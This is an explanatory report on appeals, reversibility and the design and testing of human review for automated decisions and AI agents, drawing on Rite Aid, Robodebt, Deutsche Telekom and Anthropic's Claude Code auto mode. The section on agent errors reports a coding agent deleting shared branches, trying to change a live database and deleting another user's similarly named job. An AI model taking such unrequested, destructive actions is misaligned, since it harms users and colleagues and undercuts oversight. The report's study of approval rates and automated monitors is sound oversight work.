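Companies have good reasons to welcome appeals. In the telephone example, clerks who recheck 5,000 random refusals spend 833 hours and correct 60 errors. If an appeal takes half an hour, the 116 appeals take 58 hours and lead to 68 corrections. Appeals therefore take less than an hour per correction, compared with about 14 hours for random rechecks, because people who know they have been wronged point the company to the errors. They also provide facts that are missing from the files. One well-documented appeal can expose the faulty name matching, and the company can then look for everyone else the fault has affected.

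The opposing view is that appeals cost the company little mainly because the burden falls on other people. If each of the 116 applicants spends two hours finding documents and writing letters, they do 232 hours of work that doesn't appear in the company's budget. The 1,914 wrongly refused people who never appeal bear the consequences of the error.

This burden can fall on people who are poorly equipped to handle it. HHS OIG found that insurers and their contractors denied 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent from everyone else. KFF concludes that the burden of denials and delays is greater for sicker and more fragile patients. An initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, which winning an appeal did not undo, and many patients had to pay a daily share of the hospital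 bill while they waited.

But appeals were relatively common for the sickest patients. Long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions, and these patients or their providers appealed 36 percent of denials, twice the share for nursing facilities. This is probably because hospitals and doctors can appeal for their patients and have staff who know how. A frail person's ability to appeal seems to depend a good deal on having someone to help. Weber has no institution to deal with the telephone company for her, and most job applicants have no institution to appeal for them either.

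Unequal access also distorts what a company learns. Suppose one fault affects 500 confident, well-informed customers, and 10 percent of them appeal. Another affects 1,000 people who have just moved to the country, and 1 percent of them appeal. The company receives 50 appeals about the first fault and 10 about the second, so it will probably fix the first one sooner, although the second harms twice as many people.

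The two positions can be reconciled because they suit different kinds of error. Only the applicant can tell the company that a hospital stay caused a missed payment, so the company can reasonably wait for the applicant to explain. But the debtor's birth date was in the company's own records, where the clerk could have found it in four minutes. Asking Weber to find that mistake saves the company a check it could have made itself, and the critics are right that this shifts the burden. The same applies to an insurer that keeps issuing denials of a certain kind although it knows it reverses 95 percent of them.

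### Errors nobody reports

People rarely appeal against a mistake in their favour. If a telephone company's system confuses a heavy debtor with a reliable namesake, the debtor gets the handset and has no reason to complain, though the company will at least notice the unpaid bills. The error can last longer when one organisation decides and another pays. Emerson (2026) reports in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* that six employers are suing UnitedHealth over claims it allegedly approved improperly. These employers fund their staff's health plans themselves, so they pay for any wrong approvals. A patient whose treatment has been paid for is unlikely to report the mistake, whether software or a person approved the claim.

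A favourable error can also harm a third person who never hears of it. If Eightfold overrates one applicant, the better candidate in second place loses the job but sees only an ordinary rejection. The Digital Services Act addresses one version of this problem by letting someone who reports a threatening post complain if the platform decides to leave it online. People can therefore challenge wrong decisions to keep posts as well as wrong decisions to remove them. Most companies have no equivalent process, and it would be hard to create one for hiring without showing applicants each other's scores.

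Some unfavourable errors are also too small to be worth an appeal. If a system wrongly adds a 3-euro fee to 50,000 telephone bills, the customers lose 150,000 euros in total, but few would spend an hour recovering 3 euros. Other errors look deserved to the person affected. An applicant who did miss a payment years ago may accept a refusal without question, even if the company's own rules say that a debt that old no longer counts.

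## What can still be undone after a decision or an agent's action

Winning an appeal does not always put a person back where they were. If the telephone company refuses Anna Weber a contract and reverses that decision two days later, she gets her contract and has lost little. If the reversal takes two months, she may already have signed a more expensive two-year contract elsewhere. The reversal would then correct the company's records, but its offer would be of no use to her.

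How reversible an error is depends on whether anyone can restore the earlier state, at what cost, and within what time. These may differ between the company's records and the affected person's life.

| Error | What a correction can restore | Cost | How long it remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked account | Access, but not the income or messages missed meanwhile | Low for the company | Indefinitely, but the losses grow daily |
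| Missed job | The application, but rarely the job itself | A second vacancy or compensation | Until the employer hires someone else |
| Public accusation | The company's records, but not what bystanders heard | An apology, perhaps damages | It is too late once someone has spoken |
| Deleted record | Everything, if a copy exists | Staff time | Until the company overwrites its last backup |
| Payment to the wrong person | The money, if the recipient returns it | Fees, perhaps a lawsuit | Until the recipient spends it |

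The harm from a wrong decision has roughly three parts:

Harm = immediate harm + (harm per day × days until correction) + cost of correction

If a company wrongly blocks the account of a delivery driver who earns 150 euros a day through its app, most of the harm builds up daily, so correcting the error on day 2 instead of day 20 saves the driver 2,700 euros. If a shop assistant wrongly accuses a customer of theft in front of the customer's colleagues, nearly all the harm is immediate, and a review that afternoon can produce little more than an apology. Reviewing decisions afterwards mainly reduces the harm that builds up until an error is corrected, so a company that relies on it needs to know which of its errors cause most of their harm immediately.

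### Rite Aid and the false face matches

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company over this in December 2023.

In its complaint, the FTC (2023) describes a database of at least tens of thousands of people, many shown in poor-quality pictures from security cameras or employees' phones. When the software matched a shopper to a picture, staff received an alert with both images and an instruction. For most people in the database, the instruction was to approach the shopper, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

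Rite Aid's employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was accurate, so the system was decision support, with a person reviewing every alert. But the alerts generally left out the software's confidence score, and Rite Aid did not require staff to check a person's identity card before making them leave. The company's training mostly covered how to use the software and never explained how to compare two faces.

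The FTC alleges that staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, employees called the police and asked a Black woman to leave because of a match with a picture they later described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". They found the error themselves, but the woman had already been through the confrontation. Staff made this mistake even though Rite Aid's alerts generally showed them both faces, so the telephone company may be wrong to assume that its clerks will notice two different birth dates once both are on the screen.

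Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations but was glad to have reached an agreement, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has established them at trial.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal judge signed on 23 February 2024, bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores or online for five years. It gave the company 45 days to delete its photos and videos of shoppers, along with any models or algorithms derived from them, and required it to tell other companies that had received this material to delete it too.

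If Rite Aid uses another biometric system, such as voice recognition, it must notify people in writing before it takes any action that could harm them, or at the time of the action if advance notice is not feasible. Advance notice would give a wrongly matched shopper a chance to show an identity card before anyone accuses them. The settlement did much less for the people whom staff had already accused. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) points out that Rite Aid did not have to pay a fine, and the FTC's summary of the order lists no compensation for shoppers.

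### Repairing one case and repairing the system

Rite Aid's later software let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match". They did this thousands of times between December 2019 and July 2020, although they recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. The company still left pictures in the database after they had produced many false matches. An employee who recognised a bad match could spare one shopper, but the same picture could trigger an alert in another store.

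In May 2020, Rite Aid staff in the Bronx added a picture to the company's biometric database. By July, it had produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 percent of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match. The FTC's order now requires Rite Aid to check the database of any future biometric system at least monthly and remove samples linked to two or more wrong outputs, including errors it discovers through complaints. Under a rule like this, Rite Aid would probably have removed the Bronx picture by mid-June if staff had recorded two bad matches by then.

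Giving Weber her contract corrects only one of the telephone company's mistakes. To correct the system, the company first has to change the matching rule so that a shared name is no longer enough to link an applicant to a debt. Otherwise, it will keep making the same mistake while it reviews old cases. It then searches its past refusals for applicants whose birth date differs from the debtor's. Suppose it finds 900 from the past year. It has to decide each case again using the right payment record, and 300 of the applicants may have debts of their own. The company can offer contracts to the other 600 and compensate those who suffered a loss.

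If the company has reported the false debts to a credit agency, it needs to correct them there too. If it has trained a newer model on its old refusals, that model may have learned to refuse people like Weber, and the company has to retrain it.

The company can find these 600 people because its records show the mistaken identity. They don't show who was refused because of a badly chosen threshold, so the company would have to choose a new threshold and run every refusal through the system again. It can find neither group if it has deleted the old applications, as data protection law will eventually require. Rite Aid's order involves a similar trade-off, because deleting the pictures protects shoppers from further matches but makes it harder to find those whom staff wrongly accused.

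### What late repair cost in Australia

Robodebt, the Australian scheme whose staff let wrong debt notices through, used a simple calculation instead of AI. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If they had claimed benefits while out of work and truthfully reported no income, it looked as if they had hidden income.

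The fault could affect anyone whose income varied during the year, so resolving individual complaints could not have been enough. By 2019 the scheme had wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money.

The government paid most refunds in late 2020, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. A court approved a first settlement in June 2021, and in September 2022 people received about A$112 million in additional payments, calculated much like interest on the money they had repaid. Refunds and interest could return money but could not undo the other harm. SBS reports that some people had gone without food or died by suicide as a result of the scheme. The first settlement also did not take account of what a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, later uncovered.

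Lawyers for the victims appealed in September 2024, and the Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the additional compensation at A$475 million, with up to A$60 million more for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. There are about 125,000 registered claimants, so the compensation averages A$3,800 per person and the administration up to A$480.

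Claimants can choose a fixed payment, which should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, for which payments should start in mid-2028. Some will therefore wait about nine years after the scheme's last wrong accusations. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the government also had to plan legislation to stop its own tax and welfare rules from reducing the payments.

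The new settlement pays only people who registered by the March 2026 deadline or the late deadline in May. People who didn't register because they had moved house or ignored the notice get nothing from it, even though the government didn't require anyone to register before it sent the original debt notices.

Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Much of this is probably refunded and cancelled debts, which the government had no right to collect. The A$475 million comes closer than the total to measuring what the delay cost, because it compensates people for harm that refunds did not repair. A telephone company's errors would be far smaller, but it would still have to find people years later and work out what each of them lost.

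### When the error is an action

Somebody could have stopped Weber's refusal while it was still only an output. An AI agent that carries out the next step itself can leave less time to intervene. Deutsche Telekom's *Medienbriefing KI-Agenten*, a September 2026 press briefing, says that people can discard a chatbot's wrong answer fairly easily, but an agent that places an order or changes data acts directly on the business.

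Deutsche Telekom uses agents to prepare its mobile network for large events. One agent searches for upcoming events, and a second compares them with antenna locations, network load and customers' experience. A third works out what the network needs, and a fourth makes the changes. An employee designed the process, but the head of the German business, Rodrigo Diehl, said the whole workflow was now automated. If the first agent got the date of a concert wrong, engineers could easily reverse the change to the network, but they could not make up for the connection the audience had lacked during the concert.

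*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI developer Anthropic, lists real errors made by the company's programming agent. In one case, the agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. In another, it tried to change a live database. In an example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a computing task. The agent picked the task with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that task could have belonged to someone else. Weber's refusal began with the same kind of mistake, but here the agent went straight from matching the name to trying to delete the task.

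Companies have several ways to limit such damage. The first is an action log, which records what each agent did, when, and with what permissions. Deutsche Telekom warns in its briefing on AI ethics that without such a log, a company can hardly tell whether an agent used the right data source or exceeded its authority.

A log also makes rollback possible, which means returning a system to an earlier state. If an agent changes Weber's address, the log has to contain both the old and the new address so that an employee or a program can restore the old one. Programmers have long used version control, which stores successive versions of their files, so users can review an agent's changes later. For this reason, Anthropic lets its agent edit files within a project without a separate check.

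Rollback gets harder as other work builds on the error. If the agent changed 300 addresses on Monday and clerks made 50 legitimate changes on Tuesday, restoring Monday morning's backup would also erase the clerks' work. The company would instead have to reverse the agent's 300 changes individually and check whether any customer had since moved again. Rollback also works only within the company's own systems. It can restore Weber's address, but it can't retrieve a bill already sent to a stranger or make a bank return a payment.

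Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the number of things that can go wrong. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent receives only the access it needs for its task. Deutsche Telekom gives the example of an agent that checks invoices and does not need permission to change data throughout the finance system. The company adds that reviewing permissions one by one is not enough, because permissions that are harmless separately can have serious effects together. For example, an agent that can both edit bank details and issue refunds can send money to the wrong person on its own.

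A company can require a person's approval before an agent takes a step that is costly or hard to reverse. In Deutsche Telekom's examples, an agent may search for flights but needs consent before it buys a ticket. In customer service, it may prepare a contract change but not make it. In the network, it may diagnose a fault and recommend a remedy, but critical configuration changes need additional approval.

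### Deutsche Telekom's agent platforms

In September 2026 Deutsche Telekom began offering other organisations two products for running agents. The company's *Many AI agents, one command center* describes the T-AI Agent Platform, for smaller companies that want to automate a defined process, and the T-AI Agentic Hub, for large companies and public authorities whose agents come from several suppliers.

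The hub shows which AI model each agent uses, which systems it can access and what it has done. In Deutsche Telekom's *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide*, Sven Giesselbach of T-Systems explains that the hub rates agents' actions by risk and determines when a person has to intervene. Customers can set it to always require approval for particularly critical actions. He wants "the right level of control" for each action rather than maximum control everywhere, and holds the company that uses the agent responsible for mistakes.

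The Spanish bank Banco Sabadell is using the hub for legal claims and customer service. Agents read and classify incoming legal claims, identify missing documents and organise the file. The bank's legal department then checks and approves the results. A lawyer therefore has a chance to find the agents' errors before they leave the bank, but sees the file as the agents have arranged it.

The launch announcement and the interview cover logs, access rights, cost limits and approvals, but neither mentions a function for undoing an agent's actions. Customers would have to arrange that in the systems where the agent makes its changes. Deutsche Telekom gives no figures on how many wrong actions its controls have stopped.

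The company warns in its ethics briefing that people who click through thousands of requests a day may be only nominally in control, and that a human in the loop is no "magic" guarantee of safety. It also points out that an agent which needs confirmation for every minor step saves little work. The briefing gives no data on this, but a developer of agents had published some in August.

### How often people approve

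Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); an earlier figure was 93 percent. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve most of them. Users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans for whole tasks. They may reject a plan because they want something different, so this figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors. But it suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to its individual steps.

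To measure how often people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which another AI model assesses each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

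Unlike the experiments with doctors and trainee teachers, this one tested people on a single error among many harmless requests, which is closer to daily work at the telephone company. But the testers worked in a test environment, and they might have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default for many customers.

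Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions flagged by its safety systems, on a scale from 0 for a fully reversible action to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Of the sessions where users approved actions themselves, 6.3 percent contained an action scoring 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users could choose between the two modes, so the groups may also have differed in their tasks or habits.

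### Every step or a few chosen points

If a person approves every step, nobody has to know in advance which steps are dangerous. This is useful with a new agent, whose mistakes the company has yet to discover, and it is practical while the agent takes few actions. The drawback is that reviewers stop reading the steps they approve.

Suppose the telephone company's agent carries out 2,000 actions a day in customer accounts, and 40 of them are irreversible. If 1 percent of all actions are wrong, the agent makes 5,000 errors in 250 working days, 100 of them irreversible. One clerk can review either all 2,000 actions for approval or only the 40 irreversible ones. The table uses the 5 percent detection rate from late in Anthropic's sessions for the first option and an assumed rate of 60 percent for the second.

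| | Approve every action | Approve only irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per action | 15 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Clerk's hours per day | 8.3 | 8 |
| Irreversible errors stopped, of 100 | 5 | 60 |
| Reversible errors stopped, of 4,900 | 245 | 0 |

With a few chosen points, the clerk stops 55 more irreversible errors and 245 fewer reversible ones. This is better if an irreversible error does at least about four and a half times as much harm as a reversible one. This break-even ratio falls if the company regularly checks its log, because it can then find and undo some of the reversible errors. If nobody checks the log, 4,900 reversible errors remain uncorrected.

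An automated check of every action can be combined with human approval at a few points, but the check will also miss some errors. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Anthropic's agent had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17 percent. Anthropic conceded that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses the automated check for all his own code but reviews the agent's actions himself when they affect other teams. Requiring approval there makes sense because he can fix his own files, but he can't undo colleagues having read a mistaken comment on theirs.

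Choosing when to require human approval is hard, because an action that can be undone one day may be irreversible the next. If a telephone company's AI agent enters the wrong bank account number for a customer on Monday, a clerk can correct it in seconds. If the agent pays a refund into that account on Tuesday, the company may be unable to recover the money. The company could let the agent change account numbers freely but require a clerk's approval for the first payment to any new account.

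## How to make human review work and test whether it does

Having a clerk approve the first payment to a new bank account protects the telephone company's customer only if the clerk notices a wrong account number. A company can make that more likely by changing what reviewers see, which cases they get and how much time they have. It also has to test whether the changes work. Airports and cancer screening programmes have routines for this that other organisations could copy.

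### A judgement and information of the reviewer's own

To reduce automation bias, the company can hide the system's recommendation until the clerk has recorded a judgement. In the experiments described earlier, this helped trainee teachers, who had facts to check, but not physicians, who had to rely on an impression. Ghanem suggests tracking how many decisions have a judgement recorded this way and how often it differs from the system's recommendation. Kasneci and Kasneci would also have people justify high-stakes decisions in their own words. Recording judgements and writing justifications both take extra time, and clerks in a hurry may paste the same sentence into each file.

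Clerks also need information that the system didn't use, such as the applicant's own documents or a telephone call. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* shows how much a different kind of checker can add. Inspectors and a detection model judged 33,819 security X-ray images, and an expert reassessed their decisions. Of the 8,627 images that should have been rejected, the model caught 840 that the inspectors wrongly cleared, and the inspectors caught 339 that the model wrongly cleared.

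According to the expert's reassessment, no threat was missed by both. Rejecting every image that either flagged would therefore have caught all the threats, but it would also have raised false alarms from 1,224 for the inspectors alone to 5,697. A company that adds an independent check has to pay for the check and for somebody to settle the disagreements.

### Which cases, and how many

Reviewers who have to check everything run short of time, so a company can send them only the cases where the system is uncertain or a mistake would do serious harm. The telephone company might send them applications with a missing birth date, applications with an estimated risk just above the limit, and applications from people who would lose an existing number. Participants in Faas and colleagues' workshops had a better experience when they concentrated on borderline answers than when they checked every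 answer.

This approach misses errors the system makes with high confidence, such as the match between Anna Weber and her namesake. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the problem for American food benefits. Even if the AI flagged every error of the kinds it can detect, reviewing only flagged cases would bring just 21 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review, which also finds errors in unflagged cases, would raise the number to 27.

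A random sample serves the same purpose at the telephone company, and it also includes people who never appeal. Because each correction takes about 14 hours, as calculated earlier, the sample is mainly useful for estimating how many errors remain and finding new kinds of error.

A limit on cases per hour prevents the company from making up for a shortage of reviewers by cutting reviews to 90 seconds. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how detection rises with effort, using an AI reviewer because researchers can control its effort exactly. The reviewer checked drafts with one wrong figure planted in each. It caught none of the errors without looking anything up, 32 percent with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. In another test, 30 percent of the drafts contained an error, but when the researchers told the reviewer that only 3 percent did, it made about seven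 fewer lookups per draft.

People may behave differently, but a company can run the same tests on its clerks, using minutes instead of lookups. Limiting how many files clerks review per hour reduces coverage. At five files an hour, the telephone company's two clerks can check 50 of the 400 daily refusals in their combined ten hours, so the company has to decide what happens to the other 350.

### Freedom to disagree, and practice without AI

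Clerks who expect trouble for overriding the system have a reason to confirm its decisions. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can undermine oversight by rewarding people for accepting AI outputs quickly. The telephone company could drop such targets, ask for the same short explanation whether a clerk confirms or overrides, and assess clerks on a rechecked sample of their decisions. The argument for these changes is based mostly on failures such as Robodebt, and there is little direct evidence of how much they help clerks detect errors. The company would also have to tolerate some honest but wrong overrides.

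Regular practice without AI is meant to keep reviewers from losing the skill to check AI decisions. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), American nuclear regulators require regular practice from reactor operators. An operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, and every operator takes an annual operating test.

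The evidence that practice preserves skill is observational. Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. Aviation also shows that encouraging practice is not enough. In 2013 the US regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later auditors found that the regulator could not determine how often pilots did so.

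In Gan and Gan's model, better software can make the problem worse, because an organisation with an excellent automated checker has less reason to train its people. In their example, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, but 21.5 percent when it first fails. With the weakest checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75 percent. Keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors during any failure would raise costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the best checker. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate why a company should not expect skilled reviewers to remain available without paying for it.

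### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose the telephone company's clerks review 1,000 refusals and override ten, or 1 percent. Whether that rate is good depends on how often the system errs and whether the clerks overrode the right decisions.

| | System errs in 1% of cases | System errs in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals before review | 10 | 100 |
| Detection rate if all ten overrides are right | 100% | 10% |
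| Wrong decisions that stand if all ten are right | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions that stand if all ten are wrong | 20 | 110 |

An override rate far below the system's error rate is alarming, because the clerks must be missing most errors. A matching rate proves little, as the earlier comparison of two clerks showed. The company therefore needs an independent estimate of the system's error rate and a direct measure of how many errors the clerks catch.

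### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A company can directly measure how many errors its reviewers catch by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue. If it seeds 50 wrong refusals over three months and the clerks reverse 30, they have caught 60% of the seeded errors.

Detection rate = 30 / 50 = 60%

Standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 6.9 percentage points

95% range ≈ 60% ± 1.96 × 6.9 points, or 46% to 74%

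The clerks may be catching anywhere from fewer than half to almost three quarters of such errors. If they reverse 34 in the next three months, the company can't conclude that they have improved. It would need 200 seeded errors to halve the uncertainty.

The test also has to include correct refusals. Otherwise, as Gan and Gan point out, a reviewer who reversed every decision would appear to have perfect detection. If the clerks reverse 6 of 200 refusals that the company has verified as correct, their false alarm rate is 3 percent, with a range of roughly 1 to 6 percent.

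Good seeded errors are hard to make. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test that planted errors in psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that AI models found them too easily for the test to be useful. Deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure, produced harder ones. The telephone company could similarly remove a birth date from a file, or reuse mistakes found through appeals.

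Clerks may still find the planted errors easier to spot than the system's own. Ghanem proposes a ratio that would reveal this, originally for software that checks other software. If clerks miss 80 percent of the genuine errors that a later audit uncovers but only 40 percent of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the test makes the review look better than it is. A ratio near 1 means that the system's own errors are no harder for clerks to spot than the planted ones. Planted errors cannot be used to measure how well reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody has thought to plant.

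### Test images at airports

Airport security staff face this kind of test during ordinary work. Software adds stored X-ray pictures of bombs, guns or knives to the images of some passengers' bags, records whether the screener reacts, and gives feedback. Screeners at one European airport detected 88 percent of the projected threats on average, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

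The test images are also meant to improve detection. Real threats are so rare that screeners become less inclined to report one, and the test images make threats appear more often. Seeded errors might help the telephone company's clerks in the same way, since only one refusal in 50 is wrong.

But screeners can recognise some of the projections as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. The ratings suggest that about a third contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. The problem was much smaller when the software projected the threat onto a packed bag instead of onto loose items in a tray.

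### Double reading in breast screening

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each X-ray image independently. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a consensus conference or an arbitrator may settle their disagreements. A company can use a similar blind second review on a sample of its decisions. The second clerk sees neither the system's recommendation nor the first clerk's decision, and a third person resolves any difference. This finds real errors as well as seeded ones, but misses those that both clerks make.

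Later outcomes can reveal some of the remaining errors. If a woman develops cancer between two screenings, radiologists can re-examine the earlier image. But *Look how far we have come* reports only about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in high-income countries, so collecting enough data to judge one reader can take several years.

British programmes therefore also use test sets. Everyone who reads breast screening images in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that provides 60 cases, many of them difficult, twice a year. *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023) describes an optional set designed to reduce false alarms. Among the 317 readers who took this set and the rounds before and after it, the share of cases they would have called back for more tests fell significantly. England's lung screening programme has a similar annual test. According to *Ensuring radiology reporting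 quality across a national lung cancer screening program*, mildly weak results may lead to monitoring in the next round, and very weak ones to a resit and a discussion with the responsible radiologist.

Screening programmes have also tested complete processes that combine people and AI. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to a process in which AI scored each image from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

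*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports two years of follow-up of the women. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for double reading, and both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. Cancers between screenings were no more common with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent.

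*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and an image with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. One radiologist with AI detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists did. AI can therefore work well in screening whether or not radiologists see its output, provided somebody has tested the arrangement.

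A good result may not hold for the next version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. Under MASAI's rule, an update like this would change which women get a second reader.

England is now running a larger trial, EDITH. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million. 张 (2026) reports in Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that at least one radiologist will still read every image. The health service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as current practice. Companies rarely have an outcome as clear as cancer,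 but the telephone company could also randomly assign applications to two kinds of review and compare the results.

### What these measures cost

Reviewing fifty seeded errors at ten minutes each takes just over eight of the telephone company clerks' 625 hours a quarter. Preparing realistic cases takes longer, and somebody has to remove them before a false letter goes out. Distrust may be a bigger problem, because clerks can feel that the company is trying to trap them and start looking for test cases instead of errors. In a German company, the works council would probably have a say, since the test monitors employees' performance. The company can reduce distrust by announcing the tests, reporting results for the team, and using low individual scores only to offer training. Airports go further and remove weak screeners from duty, which is easier to justify because those screeners could miss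 a bomb.

Fully independent review also removes much of the saving that led the company to automate. As calculated earlier, a ten-minute check of every refusal would take about ten full-time clerks. MASAI avoided most of this work by assigning a second reader only to images with the highest score, about a tenth of the total, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The telephone company can likewise reserve independent review for doubtful cases and a small sample.

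No unaided reviewer can tell from a file whether an applicant's estimated 30 percent risk of not paying should be 20 percent. The company has to test such estimates against later payments, as described earlier, and have its clerks check the facts behind them.

### Automated checks, narrower use or no AI

For errors that follow a clear rule, an automated check is usually better than a person. Software can compare two birth dates in every application at almost no cost and without fatigue. Where such fixed checks exist, Ghanem prefers them to AI because they don't miss errors for the same reasons the AI does, but they cover only the faults their designers anticipated.

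AI checkers cover more kinds of error, but some are very good and others nearly useless. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and tested several AI systems on them. One system caught 91 percent of numerical errors in astrophysics papers, partly by writing and running its own code, while two others caught less than 3 percent of all errors. A company should therefore give an automated checker the same planted-error test as its clerks.

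Letting a system make fewer kinds of decisions can reduce the need for review. If the telephone company's system may accept applicants but never refuse them, the company mostly just loses handsets when the system makes a mistake, and clerks decide the remaining applications. Giving up automation altogether makes sense if clerks working alone do less harm than the system and its reviewers together, at a price the company can afford. The company can test this before buying the software by giving the same few hundred settled applications to both groups. Ghanem also describes cases for more automation, such as when actions are easy to undo, or when there are so many that reviewers would only rubber-stamp them.

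### A review plan for telephone contracts

The telephone company should first fix its name matching, so that Weber gets her contract without a clerk's help. Suppose 8 of the 400 daily refusals are still wrong for other reasons, such as a payment the company recorded late.

The system holds back 30 doubtful refusals a day for a clerk to decide. These include disputed debts, records without a birth date and risk estimates just above the limit. The clerk checks the facts and records a judgement before seeing the recommendation. The other 370 refusals go out automatically, if the company has a legal basis for that, in a letter that gives the reason and explains how to appeal. The clerks' ten hours a day then look like this:

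| Work | Cases a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful refusals, before the letter goes out | 30 | 12 | 360 |
| Random sample of the other refusals | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Appeals | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Seeded errors, mixed in with the rest | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Blind second reviews, without the system's output | 4 | 12 | 48 |

The blind reviews also give the clerks regular practice without AI. Suppose the doubtful cases contain five of the eight daily errors and clerks recognise 80 percent of the errors they see. They would then correct about 1,016 of the year's 2,000 wrong refusals, 1,000 of them before the applicant receives a letter. With a false alarm rate of 2 percent, they would also turn about 175 correct decisions into wrong ones. That would leave about 1,159 wrong decisions before appeals, roughly two fifths fewer than without the plan. The company has to check these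 assumptions in the first few months.

The plan also needs thresholds at which the company stops refusing people, set before anyone has a reason to argue about them.

| Signal | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors that clerks catch | Fewer than 34 of 50 in a quarter | Stop refusing doubtful applicants until clerks pass a new test |
| Wrong refusals in the random sample | 12 or more of 625 in a quarter | Stop all automatic refusals |
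| Wrong refusals with the same cause | Three in a week | Switch off the rule responsible and search past refusals |
| Waiting time for doubtful cases | More than two days | Offer the applicants a contract without a handset |

Clerks who catch 80 percent of seeded errors on average would fall below 34 by chance in about one quarter out of 70. If their average dropped to 60 percent, they would fall below 34 in about 84 percent of quarters. In the random sample, clerks would normally find about four wrong refusals a quarter. If the error rate among automatic refusals rose from 0.8 to 3 percent, they would find about 15 on average and reach the threshold in about four out of five quarters.

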